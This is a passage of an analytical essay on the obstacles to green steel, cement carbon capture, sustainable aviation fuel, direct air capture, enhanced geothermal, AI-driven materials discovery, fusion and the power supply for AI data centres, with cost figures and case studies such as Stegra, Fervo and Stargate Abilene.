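Construction slowed while Stegra looked for money, and the plant did not start at the end of 2025 as originally planned, according to The Next Web's *The Wallenberg family rescues Europe’s flagship green steel project*. In June 2026 a group led by Wallenberg Investments provided €1.4 billion.

On 30 September Stegra announced that finishing the plant would cost significantly more than it had assumed in June. *Stegra seeks additional capital, appoints new ceo* (Haas, 2026) reports that the owners mainly blamed the expense of getting work going again after the slowdown, along with inflation. The shortage of money had raised the cost, which then made the shortage worse. In November, Bloomberg's sources said Stegra needed at least $2 billion more, according to Dagens PS's *Källor* (2026). Financial advisers to the Swedish government began reviewing the company on 27 November, according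 to *Sweden to review potential additional government support for Stegra* (Silva, 2026).

If Stegra raises the $2 billion, its funding will reach about €9.7 billion, €3.2 billion more than in 2025. Spread over 20 years at 8% interest, the extra money adds about €130 to the cost of each tonne of steel, even if the plant always runs at full capacity.

On 30 October 2026, green steel in northern Europe sold at a premium of €120–200 per tonne, or 16–27% above the ordinary price of about €746 (Haas, 2026, *European green flat steel demand remains subdued; construction provides pockets of interest*). One producer said that premiums were "hard to sell". The green steel market also includes steel made from scrap, so the premium doesn't measure the cost of using hydrogen. Argus' *Pure green steel costs almost double NW EU HRC price* (2025) put the operating cost of hydrogen-based steel at €1,074 per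 tonne at the end of 2024, €544 more than that of blast-furnace steel.

Trade policy has since narrowed the gap between that cost and the market price. Import restrictions helped push ordinary steel to about €800 by late November (Silva, 2026, *European coil and green steel round-up*). Stegra should also have lower electricity costs than the average European plant, so it may do better than the Argus figure suggests.

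### Brevik's cement plant

In June 2025, the German company Heidelberg Materials opened the cement industry's first industrial-scale carbon capture plant at Brevik in Norway. A liquid absorbs carbon dioxide from the kiln's exhaust and releases it when heated. Ships carry the liquefied carbon dioxide to a terminal on Norway's west coast for storage under the seabed.

The capture plant can capture 400,000 tonnes of CO2 a year, half of the cement plant's emissions, according to Heidelberg Materials' *Pioneering the transformation to net zero*. It runs on waste heat from the kiln, which isn't enough to capture much more.

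The Brevik cement plant captured only 58,000 tonnes of CO2 in 2025 (Andersen 2026, *Fanget kun 58.000 tonn CO2 fra sementfabrikken i fjor*). That is about 7% of its normal yearly emissions, and less than a third of what it would have captured in half a year at full capacity. First-of-a-kind capture plants often start slowly, so one partial year is weak evidence of how Brevik will run later.

The Norwegian government pays about two-thirds of the cost of Longship, the programme that covers Brevik, the ships, the storage site and a waste-burning plant in Oslo. Customers pay some of the rest. Heidelberg had sold all its low-carbon cement for 2025 by the time the capture unit opened, according to Global Cement's *Heidelberg Materials launches carbon capture and storage unit at Brevik cement plant*. The company credits the captured carbon to part of its output, so it can sell some cement as near-zero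 even though half the cement plant's emissions still escape.

Estimates of the cost of capturing, transporting and storing carbon dioxide from European cement plants are typically €100–200 per tonne. Making a tonne of cement emits about 0.6 tonnes of the gas. At €150 per tonne, capturing and storing all of it would add €90 to the cost of a tonne of cement, which is now roughly €120, an increase of 75%. Other capture methods might be cheaper. In August 2026 the Swiss company Holcim opened a demonstration plant in Germany that separates the gas with membranes, according to International Cement Review's *Holcim commissions membrane CO2 capture unit at Höver plant* (2026).

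### Aviation fuel

Nearly all sustainable aviation fuel today comes from used cooking oil, animal fat and similar materials. Refiners treat them with hydrogen to remove the oxygen, producing a fuel that existing aircraft can burn when it is blended with fossil jet fuel. The process is commercial, but there is far too little waste oil to replace fossil jet fuel. A few companies have started making jet fuel from alcohol.

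Producers could in principle make any amount of e-kerosene. They combine hydrogen with captured carbon dioxide to build the same molecules as in fossil jet fuel, and several small plants already do this. The main problem is the electricity required. Making a tonne takes roughly 25 megawatt-hours, while the fuel contains about 12. At €50 per megawatt-hour, the electricity costs €1,250 per tonne. Ordinary jet fuel cost €734 per tonne in Europe in 2024, according to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. Even a process that lost no energy would need €600 of electricity per tonne, in addition to the cost of the plant.

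The same agency put the 2024 price of aviation biofuel at €2,085 per tonne and estimated that e-kerosene would cost €7,695. IATA, the airlines' trade association, expected sustainable fuel to supply only 0.8% of the world's jet fuel in 2026. It said sustainable fuel cost about twice as much as fossil fuel, and up to five times as much where governments require airlines to use it. American production capacity grew tenfold in 2024 but remained a very small fraction of demand, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Solving the Clean Energy Infrastructure Finance Rubik’s Cube*.

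### Direct air capture

Carbon dioxide makes up about 0.043% of the air, so a machine has to process at least 1.3 million cubic metres of air to collect a tonne. Fans blow the air over a material that binds the gas, and heat then drives the gas off for storage underground. The theoretical minimum energy for separating it is approximately

R × T × ln(1/x) = 8.314 × 298 × ln(1/0.00043) ≈ 19.2 kJ per mole

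or about 120 kilowatt-hours per tonne. R is the gas constant, T the temperature in kelvin and x the share of carbon dioxide in the air. Actual designs use roughly 1,700 to 2,800 kilowatt-hours, mostly as heat. No industrial process gets close to the minimum, but research has much more room here than with electrolysers.

Direct air capture costs roughly $500 to $1,000 per tonne, and early plants have cost more. If capturing a tonne takes 2,000 kilowatt-hours, the energy would cost $100 at $50 per megawatt-hour. Most of the money goes to equipment, maintenance and replacing the material that binds the carbon dioxide. A longer-lasting material, perhaps one designed with AI, could therefore save more than a more energy-efficient one.

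Climeworks, a Swiss company, opened its Mammoth plant in Iceland in 2024 with a planned capacity of 36,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The Icelandic newspaper Heimildin reported that the plant had captured 105 tonnes in its first ten months. Climeworks had installed only part of the equipment by then, but its older plant nearby had also fallen well short of capacity.

In the IEA's 2022 net-zero scenario, direct air capture collects about 980 million tonnes of CO2 a year by 2050. That would take some 27,000 plants the size of Mammoth, all working as planned. At 2,000 kilowatt-hours per tonne, they would use about 2,000 terawatt-hours a year, or 6% of the world's current electricity. At $500 per tonne, they would cost $490 billion a year.

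### Cancelled and delayed projects

Companies and governments gave these reasons for some of the main setbacks of 2025.

| Project | What happened | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| ArcelorMittal, two German steelworks | Dropped plans for hydrogen-ready plants and gave up €1.3 billion in public money | Expensive energy and a weak market |
| Cleveland-Cliffs, Ohio steelworks | Dropped its hydrogen plan | No hydrogen would be available |
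| Shell, Rotterdam biofuel plant | Abandoned construction | The plant would not be competitive |
| US Department of Energy, 24 demonstration projects | Cancelled $3.7 billion in awards | Poor return for taxpayers |
| Climeworks | Cut about a fifth of its jobs | Doubts about its next American plant and a weaker economy |

Projects continued to run into trouble in 2026, when Stegra faced a funding crisis. Heidelberg has also paused a carbon capture project at Geseke in Germany, according to Global Cement's *Heidelberg Materials pauses GeZero carbon capture project in Geseke*.

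None of the reasons in the table is that the process didn't work, which supports the view that economics and policy are to blame. But companies have an incentive to blame energy prices and governments rather than their own technology. Needing unusually cheap power or scarce hydrogen is also partly a technical problem.

The American cancellations also directly set back invention, because the 24 projects included first plants for Sublime Systems and Brimstone, two start-ups with new ways of making cement without heating limestone.

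### Three different obstacles

People often say that these industries "lack the technology", which can mean three different things.

In some cases, money for construction wouldn't solve the problem yet because there is no working technology to build. Nobody can build a battery aircraft for long flights. Companies can make iron without hydrogen by running an electric current through molten ore, but nobody has shown that the electrodes last for years in a full-size plant at about 1,600°C.

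Sometimes the process works but the product costs too much. E-kerosene is the clearest example. Small plants produce usable fuel, but it costs about ten times as much as fossil kerosene.

In other cases a plant might cover its costs, but nobody will finance the first one. The Federation of American Scientists describes a "missing middle" between investors who put small sums into risky start-ups and those who put large sums into proven infrastructure. It points out that a solar company can test a few panels cheaply and predict fairly well how a huge solar farm will perform. A steel company can't learn as much from a small test, because most of the risk is in joining large pieces of equipment together.

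One way to tell these obstacles apart is to imagine that customers agree to pay the full cost. If the plant then gets built, the obstacle is cost. If lenders still refuse to fund it because they doubt the builders will finish it, the obstacle is financing a first-of-a-kind plant. If nobody can design a plant that runs reliably, the obstacle is a lack of knowledge.

Stegra mostly has the financing problem, since it had customers and still ran short of money. Brevik had both problems, and the Norwegian government dealt with them by paying most of the cost. Direct air capture has all three problems to some degree, because the machines work but have run far below their planned capacity.

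The Federation of American Scientists argues that capital exists, the technologies are ready, and the constraint is poor coordination between policies, markets and investors. This is convincing for solar farms and batteries, and partly for steel. It is much less convincing for e-kerosene, because even with perfect coordination the fuel would still be several times too expensive.

### Would a carbon price or guaranteed buyers be enough?

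Many economists would answer that governments should make emitters pay and let companies find the cheapest solution. The price needed is

extra cost per tonne of product / tonnes of carbon dioxide avoided

The table uses the figures above and assumes that biofuel avoids 80% of the emissions from burning jet fuel and e-kerosene 90%.

| Product | Extra cost per tonne | Carbon dioxide avoided | Carbon price needed |
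|---|---|---|---|
| Cement with capture | €90 | 0.6 tonnes | €150 |
| Hydrogen-based steel | €544 | 2 tonnes | about €270 |
| Aviation biofuel | €1,351 | 2.5 tonnes | about €540 |
| E-kerosene | €6,961 | 2.8 tonnes | about €2,500 |
| Direct air capture | not applicable | 1 tonne | $500–1,000 |

An EU emission permit cost about €75 in 2025, and steel and cement makers still received many of theirs free. The EU plans to end the free permits by 2034 and has started charging importers for emissions, so the incentive to cut them will grow. A much higher carbon price could make carbon capture at cement plants profitable. Raising the price enough to make e-kerosene competitive wouldn't make sense, because airlines could burn fossil fuel and pay for direct air capture at well under half the extra cost of e-kerosene, if enough capture plants existed.

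Guaranteed buyers can help without a high carbon price across the whole economy. In an advance purchase commitment, customers promise to buy a product at an agreed price if the company delivers it, and the company can show the contract to lenders. Frontier, a fund started in 2022 by Stripe, Alphabet and other companies, promised $925 million for carbon removal on these terms. At $500 per tonne, that would buy 1.85 million tonnes in total, under 0.2% of the removal required in one year of the IEA's scenario.

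Supporters can point out that the premium is often a small part of the final product's price. A car contains about a tonne of steel, so an extra €544 adds less than 2% to the price of a €30,000 car. They can also argue that buying early helps fund invention, as it did with solar panels, where a subsidised market paid for much of the research.

These are good arguments for building the first few plants, but weaker ones for relying on a premium for decades. The world made 1.84 billion tonnes of steel in 2024, about 70% of it from ore. If each tonne made from ore cost €544 more, the extra cost would be about €700 billion a year. Costs would fall with experience, and many countries have cheaper electricity than Europe. But even a third of that sum would require governments to keep paying, or keep making others pay, through many elections, and the American cancellations show how quickly governments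 can stop.

The EU requires aviation fuel suppliers to blend in e-kerosene from 2030, which in theory guarantees a market. Yet in early 2024 the campaign group Transport & Environment counted 25 large e-kerosene projects in Europe, none of which had a final investment decision. Investors may doubt that governments will enforce an expensive rule, and few airlines will sign long contracts for fuel that could become cheaper later.

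A cheaper process could spread with much less political support, as solar panels did in Pakistan. Much of the future demand for steel and cement will come from countries that can't easily afford a premium, so a large premium is a reason to look for a better process.

A newly invented process would also take time to reach full scale. HYBRIT started in 2016 and opened its pilot in 2020, but the first large plant based on similar chemistry is still unfinished. If AI found a better way to make iron, someone would still have to build a pilot and then persuade lenders to finance the first full-size plant, as Stegra has been trying to do.

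## Geothermal wells, new materials and fusion

Enhanced geothermal power went from a working pilot to a commercial power plant in about three years, while the first large hydrogen-based steel plant is still unfinished. An ordinary geothermal plant needs underground heat, water, and cracks that let the water flow, and few places have all three. An enhanced geothermal system adds the water and cracks to hot, dry, solid rock, which is far more common.

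Drillers sink two wells into the hot rock and steer them sideways so that they run side by side for one or two kilometres. Crews pump water at high pressure into one section of a well at a time to open cracks between the wells. Once the plant is running, cold water goes down one well, heats up as it flows through the cracks and comes up the other. Its heat drives a turbine at the surface, and pumps send the cooled water down again.

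The idea of joining two wells with a series of parallel cracks dates from the 1970s, according to *Update on the Geology, Temperature, Fracturing, and Resource Potential* (2025) by Fercho, Norbeck and colleagues. They work for Fervo Energy, the Houston company that has taken the method furthest. Popular Science's *An American start-up claims it just set a geothermal energy record* reports that engineers have tried to make it commercial ever since. They lacked affordable ways to drill long horizontal wells and to crack rock in many controlled stages. The idea took about fifty years to reach the market, and much of the invention it needed came from oil and gas companies, which developed both techniques for shale, where they already had customers for the fuel.

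The geometry of the cracks decides how long the heat lasts. In the model that Fercho and colleagues use, which dates from 1975, the drop in the water's temperature depends mainly on

(q / A)² × t

where q is the flow of water, A is the total area of the cracks and t is time. Doubling the area at the same flow makes the heat last four times as long. The gain is smaller once neighbouring cracks start to cool the same rock, so engineers can't simply pack more of them into a short well. They also need longer wells, and that makes the cost of drilling very important.

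### Fervo's drilling times

Fervo drilled its first two horizontal wells at Project Red, a pilot in Nevada, and then moved to Cape Station, a much larger site in Utah. The table uses figures from Fervo Energy (2026) and, for the Blanford site, from a separate announcement by Fervo Energy (2026).

| Well | Length | Rock temperature | Days | Metres per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Red, first horizontal well, 2022 | 3.4 km | 177°C | 70 | 49 |
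| Cape Station, fastest well of the first phase | about 4.4 km | 204°C | 21 | about 210 |
| Blanford, Utah, vertical test well, 2026 | 3.4 km | over 290°C | under 11 | over 310 |
| Cape Station, Sawtooth 7, 2026 | 5.9 km | 238°C | 21 | 282 |

The second pilot well took 58 days, according to thinc.blog's *Geothermal Breakthroughs Show Big Potential* (2024), which repeats Fervo's own account. In 2025, a test well at Cape Station reached 271°C rock in 16 days of drilling, the petroleum engineering magazine JPT reported. Fervo says the cost per well fell from $9.4 million to $4.8 million over the first four horizontal wells at Cape Station.

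The 70% cut in drilling time that Fervo often quotes overstates the average improvement, because it compares the company's first well with its fastest. The increase in metres drilled per day is still large, and Sawtooth 7 went through hotter rock than the pilot wells.

Fervo's engineers had planned for drilling time to fall by 18% with each doubling of the number of wells, which was the improvement between their first two. After eight horizontal wells, they put the actual learning rate at 35% (El-Sadi, Gierke and colleagues, 2024, *Review Of Drilling Performance In A Horizontal EGS Development*). Eight wells is three doublings, so the eighth should take 55% (0.82³) of the first well's time at the planned rate and 27% (0.65³) at the higher one. Eight wells from one company is a small sample, and six of them were in the same valley.

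Most of the equipment already existed. Fervo used diamond-tipped drill bits from the shale industry, lubricants, and coolers for the drilling fluid. It also had public data from Utah FORGE, a neighboring government-funded test site. The crews changed one thing at a time and examined every worn bit. For example, they found that long drill pipes stretch, so a bit that seemed clear of the rock was still touching it and broke when it turned. Once crews lifted the pipe higher, far fewer bits failed.

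In the solar panel study, learning by doing accounted for only 7% of the fall in cost. It seems to matter much more in drilling, though some of Fervo's trials were careful enough to count as research. Either way, the company had to drill real wells to learn what it did. The crews couldn't have found out where they were going wrong from a faster computer model unless someone had thought to include the stretch in the pipe.

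The gains will probably slow. Vernon (2026) points out in *Updating on Geothermal's 2025 Progress (in 2026)* that only the time spent cutting rock is falling quickly. Other jobs, such as lowering steel casing or pumping cement, are already close to their physical limits. Fervo can still get more power from each well by making it longer, wider or hotter.

### Cape Station in late 2026

The first unit at Cape Station entered commercial operation on 30 September 2026 after 23 months of construction, according to Fervo Energy. The company says this was ahead of schedule; the margin was one day. The unit's capacity is 33 MW. Two more of the same size should follow by 1 January 2027, and another 400 MW in 2028. By November the second unit was sending test power to the grid (Johansen, 2026, *Fervo Energy Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*).

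The first three units cost about $7,000 per kilowatt. Fervo expects $5,500 for the next 400 MW and wants to reach $3,000. Going from 100 MW to 500 MW is 2.3 doublings, so the expected saving implies that cost falls about 10% with each doubling of capacity. At that rate, reaching $3,000 would take about eight doublings from the first 100 MW, or about 26 GW, which is three times an independent study's estimate of what the whole site could support. At 20%, the historical rate for solar panels, it would take only about 1.4 GW. The $3,000 target therefore depends on much faster learning than Fervo expects in its next phase, or on better rock.

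Fervo's contracts pay $100 to $130 per megawatt-hour, according to Huq (2026), three to four times the average cost of onshore wind power. Buyers accept this price partly because the plant runs day and night. Many of the early contracts also came from a California rule that made power companies buy this kind of electricity, so a guaranteed market helped here too. In August 2026 Fervo signed a contract to supply Google with 396 MW from Cape Station (Fervo Energy, 2026). It added about $4.7 billion over 15 years to Fervo's order book, or roughly $90 per megawatt-hour if the plant never stops.

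Nobody knows yet how long the rock will stay hot enough. In a 2023 test, Project Red looked capable of producing 3.5 MW. Over 614 days of operation, it averaged about 1.4 MW after subtracting the power used by the wells' own equipment, according to Barnard (2026) in *Fervo Has Reached Commercial Scale. What Has It Established?*. The water coming up cooled from 173°C in November 2025 to 167°C in May 2026, then dropped to 117°C in June before recovering to 158°C in July. These temperatures are hard to interpret because operators changed the conditions during those months.

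The pilot also lost about 30% of the injected water. Fervo expects to lose 1% at commercial sites, but GeoExpro's *Has enhanced geothermal been proven at scale?* notes that this has yet to be demonstrated.

In October 2026 Morpheus Research, a short seller that would profit if Fervo's share price fell, used such problems to argue that Cape Station would fail. The share price fell by another 30%, according to Heatmap News' *Geothermal Insiders Unpack the Fervo Short* (2026). Fervo's chief executive, Tim Latimer, replied that cooling is normal and that Cape Station's wells are longer and better spaced. His defence is reasonable, since Fervo built the pilot with short wells close together to learn quickly. But Cape Station had only a few weeks of data in November, and a commercial reservoir has to last about 30 years. The plant generated 726 megawatt-hours in September, equal to 22 hours at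 full capacity.

Barnard, who had been sceptical, concedes that Fervo reached commercial scale sooner than expected but considers the lifetime cost unproven. This seems right for now. AI can't speed up thirty years of cooling, although good models could show sooner if the rock is cooling too quickly.

### A short permitting path

Fervo got its permits quickly. On 13 February 2023 the Bureau of Land Management found that exploration at Cape Station would have no significant impact (Department of Energy, 2024). The approval covered up to 29 wells on about 266 acres of public land (Bureau of Land Management, *BLM announces decision for Fervo Energy, Cape Modern Geothermal Exploration Project*). Drilling started that June. In October 2024 the bureau approved the full project, which could reach 2 GW.

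Commercial power began three years and seven months after the exploration finding, which is less time than the first federal review of the SunZia power line took.

This was easier partly because the project covers only 631 acres, 148 of them public, according to Construction Dive. A solar farm with the same capacity would need more than 10,000 acres. The bureau could also use short reviews instead of a full impact statement, and later decisions could build on them. The Department of Energy's *Completion of Environmental Review for a Proposed Federal Loan Guarantee* (2026), which cleared the next 400 MW for a possible loan guarantee, relied heavily on the bureau's work from 2024. Fervo could hire rigs and crews from the oil industry and sell its power under ordinary contracts, so no government had to create a new institution.

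Other sites may be harder to develop. Fervo's finance chief told Huq that geology still matters at today's prices, and Vernon expects most good sites to be in the western United States. Cracking rock can also cause earthquakes. A project in Basel, Switzerland, was cancelled after tremors in 2006, and a South Korean government commission blamed another for a damaging earthquake at Pohang in 2017. Regulators in crowded places are likely to be more cautious than those in rural Utah.

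Fervo still needs the grid. In August 2026 the company warned investors that it might have to cut output temporarily in 2027 because of its transmission partners' circumstances. It also plans to supply some customers directly, without waiting for a grid connection, according to Fervo Energy's *Form 8-K* (2026). Direct supply could work for a data centre next to the wells, but not for a distant city.

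### Using AI to find hidden hot water

Some natural hot water reservoirs have no hot spring or steam vent above them to show where they are. Zanskar, a company based in Utah, uses AI to look for them. Its models are trained on known reservoirs and combine data such as gravity, faults and the temperatures of old wells to rank places where heat and water might occur together. Geologists then have to drill, because a promising site can still turn out to be dry.

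The clearest find so far is Big Blind in Nevada, which Zanskar announced in December 2025. Test wells there reached water-bearing rock at about 120°C some 800 metres down. The company describes it as the first commercially promising discovery of a completely hidden reservoir in more than thirty years. Test wells alone don't show how much power the reservoir can sustain.

This is a good use of AI because each dry well it avoids saves millions of dollars. Vernon questions how many large reservoirs remain. Geologists have long been able to find big ones, so those still undiscovered may be small. They could make a company valuable without changing the country's energy supply much.

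### How GNoME predicted new crystals

AI has sped up the search for new materials far more than the search for geothermal heat. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's GNoME, which Merchant, Batzner and colleagues described in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (2023).

GNoME looks for crystals that are stable, meaning that their atoms couldn't reach a lower energy by rearranging themselves into other compounds. The test is

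energy of the crystal − lowest energy of any mixture of other known compounds with the same atoms

If the result is zero or less, the crystal should be stable. Physicists can calculate these energies with density functional theory, an approximation of quantum mechanics, but doing this for every possible crystal would take too much computing. GNoME therefore works in a loop.

1. Software proposes candidates, for example by swapping elements in known crystals.
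2. A neural network, which treats atoms as points and the links between them as lines, estimates each candidate's energy.
3. Density functional theory checks the most promising ones.
4. The network trains on the results, and the loop starts again.

GNoME added about 380,000 stable crystals to the 48,000 that researchers already knew of. Over several rounds, the share of its checked candidates that passed rose from under 6% to over 80%. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the crystals it predicted, which is good evidence that the method finds real compounds.

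In a 2024 article in *Chemistry of Materials*, the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known crystals, and more than 18,000 contained rare radioactive elements that make them impractical for products. They also objected to calling a compound a material before anyone had shown a use for it.

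These criticisms are fair when applied to the publicity, but they are less damaging to the method. A battery material must be stable, conduct ions, survive thousands of charges and be cheap to make. GNoME's energy test covers only stability, and only at absolute zero. Some crystals that pass it decompose or become disordered at the temperatures needed to make them.

### The A-Lab and its critics

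The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory tried to automate the next step. AI models trained on published recipes chose the ingredients and temperature. Robots mixed the powders, heated them in furnaces and scanned the product with X-rays. Software worked out what the sample contained and, if the target was missing, suggested another recipe. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reports that the A-Lab made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days.

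In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman, Liu and colleagues re-examined the A-Lab's X-ray data and concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials. They estimated that two-thirds of the reported successes were probably known compounds with a disordered structure. The predictions had assumed that different metal atoms alternate in a fixed pattern. In the real crystals, the metals seem to share the same positions at random, and the software couldn't reliably distinguish the two arrangements.

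The A-Lab's team replied that a person could analyse the X-rays more carefully, but that their aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. The reply has some merit, since the robots did run day and night and make compounds. But misidentifying those compounds leads to wrong conclusions, and a faster laboratory will produce more of them.

A similar problem came up in 2025 with Microsoft's MatterGen, which generates crystal structures with properties the user specifies. The team requested a certain stiffness, made one of the suggested crystals and measured a value within 20% of the target. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt then pointed out that the compound was essentially one described in 1972 and was in the model's training data.

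### From a promising sample to a product

Some newer autonomous laboratories work toward a practical goal and measure performance directly. CRESt, a system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that combines a language model, published papers, images and robots, searched for a better catalyst for a type of fuel cell. In 2025 its developers reported that it had tried more than 900 recipes and run 3,500 tests in three months. The best catalyst contained eight elements and gave 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium. A catalyst that worked in a fuel cell is stronger evidence than a predicted crystal, but much of the gain per dollar came from replacing an expensive metal.

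Investors expect much more. A former OpenAI research chief and one of GNoME's developers launched Periodic Labs in September 2025 with $300 million. The company is building laboratories in which AI can learn from its own experiments, and it hopes to find superconductors that work at higher temperatures. CuspAI, a British company, raised $100 million the same month to design materials on request, such as ones that capture carbon dioxide or clean polluted water. Neither company had a material on the market by the end of 2025, and no compound from GNoME or the A-Lab was known to be in commercial use.

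Software has helped to find at least one commercial material. HRL Laboratories in California wanted a strong aluminium alloy that wouldn't crack during 3D printing. It used data-mining software from Citrine Informatics to narrow down millions of combinations of metal powders and additives, published the result in 2017 and began selling the powder in 2019. The software was much simpler than today's AI. HRL could move quickly because it was improving a product that manufacturers already knew how to use.

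Most materials take longer. In 2009, a Japanese group made the first solar cell from perovskite, a cheap crystal that absorbs light well. The British company Oxford PV shipped its first commercial panels with a perovskite layer in 2024. During those 15 years, researchers had to make the crystal last outdoors and manufacturers had to learn to coat large areas evenly.

Suppose finding a material takes two of those 15 years. If AI made the search instantaneous, the material would still take 13 years to reach the market. AI would help much more if it could predict which samples will fail after ten years in the sun, but it needs data from old samples to learn that. Laboratories that test materials under realistic conditions could therefore matter more than longer lists of stable crystals.

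### Fusion and the control of plasma

Fusion still needs more invention than geothermal power or steel. Most designs use two heavy forms of hydrogen:

deuterium + tritium → helium + neutron + energy

Fusion fuel must be hotter than 100 million °C, and at that temperature it is a plasma, a gas of charged particles. A tokamak, the most common type of fusion machine, uses magnets to hold the plasma in a ring. The plasma is unstable and can hit the wall within milliseconds, so a control system has to adjust the magnets constantly.

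In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network by trial and error in a simulator to shape and hold fusion plasma. They then used it to control the 19 magnetic coils of TCV, a Swiss tokamak, adjusting their voltages 10,000 times a second. The network held the plasma in several shapes and kept two separate plasmas in the machine at once. Engineers normally design several controllers for this task and retune them for each new shape.

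*Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI system for preventing an instability in fusion plasma. On DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, the system estimated the risk of a tear in the magnetic field up to 300 milliseconds ahead, then changed the plasma's heating and shape to avoid it. A person couldn't react in that time. The experiments lasted only seconds, though, and a power plant would have to avoid tears for months, under conditions that no existing machine can reproduce.

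The leading machines have each achieved or promised a different part of what a power plant needs.

| Machine | Best result or current plan |
|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility, United States | 8.6 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.08 megajoules of laser light, 2025 |
| JET, Britain, now closed | 69 megajoules in about five seconds, 2023 |
| WEST, France | Held a plasma for 22 minutes, 2025 |
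| SPARC, United States | Under construction, with a first plasma planned for 2027 |
| ITER, France | Under construction, with deuterium–tritium operation planned for 2039 |

No fusion project has produced net electricity. The National Ignition Facility's lasers draw about 300 megajoules from the grid for each shot, and its record shot released less than 3% of that as fusion energy. Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to get more energy out of SPARC's plasma than it puts in as heat, but SPARC won't generate electricity.

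SPARC also shows how slowly a new material can reach a new use. Its compact design depends on magnets made of high-temperature superconductors, which physicists discovered in the late 1980s. Manufacturers then spent decades learning to make the brittle material into long, flexible tape. In 2021, the company and its partners at MIT first tested a large magnet of the kind SPARC needs.

### What fusion still lacks

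Tritium supply is the most obvious gap. A plant producing 1 GW of fusion power for a year would consume about 56 kg of tritium, roughly twice the world's civilian stock, and half of any stock decays every 12 years. The plant would have to make its own by surrounding the plasma with lithium, which turns into tritium when a neutron hits it.

Each fusion reaction uses one tritium atom and releases one neutron, and some neutrons will always miss the lithium. Engineers therefore plan to add beryllium or lead, which release extra neutrons when struck. Nobody has yet run a system that makes, extracts and reuses enough tritium to keep a reactor going.

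Fast neutrons also damage the reactor walls. They knock atoms out of place and leave helium bubbles in the metal, which can make it brittle. Researchers have no neutron source that can test samples at the energy and intensity of a fusion power plant. Spain is building one near Granada, but it won't be ready until the 2030s. AI can suggest alloys now, and simulations can rule out some of the bad ones, but the rest will still need years of exposure to a neutron source.

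Faster research should help fusion more than it would help a power line, because so much about fusion is still unknown. But much of that research consists of building large machines. AI control could make each experiment more productive, and better simulations could reduce the number of machines needed. Suppose a fusion company needs three generations of machines, and each takes six years to build and test. Eliminating one generation would bring the plant forward by six years, while halving a one-year design stage in each would save 18 months.

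### More ideas than tests

A September 2026 survey suggests many scientists already have more ideas than they can test. Codreanu and colleagues asked 637 American and British scientists about their use of AI for *AI in Science: Early Insights*, a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The scientists said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

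A backlog of untested ideas can grow even when research hasn't slowed. Suppose a laboratory has 10 ideas a month and tests eight. If AI raises this to 20 ideas and 12 tests, the backlog grows four times as fast, but the laboratory also tests 50% more ideas. Whether this is progress depends on how good the extra ideas are, which the backlog figures don't measure.

The scientists were also judging their own backlogs. Google sells AI, so it has a reason to emphasise the hours saved, but little reason to exaggerate a queue of untested ideas. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages such as testing and checking. The quarter whose backlog shrank are an exception, and it would be useful to know whether they had automated their experiments or simply used AI to discard weak ideas sooner.

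## Data centres and their power supply

Fervo and Stegra had to persuade investors to fund each new plant. Companies that build data centres for AI have mostly been short of electricity rather than money. One large site can use as much power as a city.

The federal government has also wanted these sites built quickly. In January 2025 President Trump and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in AI infrastructure. If energy projects are slow mainly because builders lack money or determination, Stargate should have avoided the usual delays.

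### Stargate in Abilene

At the first Stargate site, in Abilene, Texas, Lancium provides the land and power infrastructure and Crusoe builds the data centre, according to Robb (2025) in *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory*. Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates the start of work to about eight months before the White House announcement, though most of its timeline is estimated from satellite images and company statements.

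| Date | Buildings in operation | Power available to the computers |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | None, land clearing begins | 0 |
| September 2025 | 1 | 103 MW |
| December 2025 | 2 | 206 MW |
| May 2026 | 4 | 412 MW |
| September 2026 | 6 | 618 MW |
| November 2026 | 8 | 824 MW |

According to Gillett (2026), in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, the whole site should draw about 1.2 GW at its peak because cooling and other equipment also use power.

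The first building at Abilene opened 16 months after land clearing began, and all eight were running after about 29 months. By comparison, a power plant that started up in 2025 had typically applied for its grid connection more than five years earlier. Thousands of people worked at Abilene around the clock. Texas approved a permit for a 360 MW gas plant on the site six days after Crusoe applied, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. Cleanview, which sells data on such projects, has not measured a faster data centre opening anywhere.

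The comparison makes Abilene look faster than it was, because the site already had a 200 MW substation, built in 2022 and expanded in 2024, that could supply the first two buildings. Counting from 2022, the first building took about three years. Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene* reports that Crusoe finished the gas plant only in January 2026, after 13 months of construction. The record opening therefore depended partly on an ordinary grid connection arranged years earlier. The site now runs on a mix of gas and grid power, some of it from local wind farms.

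Crusoe meant to finish the third and fourth buildings in March 2026, but Cleanview reports that they were still not running in June, slightly later than Epoch AI's estimate. During the first winter, problems with power and cooling equipment shut the site down for days at a time. In March 2026 OpenAI dropped its plan to expand there, and Microsoft later took the extra capacity.

Amazon's data centre for the AI company Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, uses the grid and passed 1 GW in March 2026, before Abilene did, though construction began at about the same time at both sites. The grid was also cheaper. Crusoe's chief executive put the cost of its data centres at $19.2 billion per gigawatt including the gas plants, while a building without chips typically costs $9–11 billion. But many developers can't get a grid connection of that size.

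### What builders have to wait for

In northern Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else, the wait for a grid connection has grown from two years to as much as seven. Ohio's largest utility temporarily stopped taking connection requests. Gillett argues that the United States has enough electricity and that the main constraint is connecting new users and power plants to the grid.

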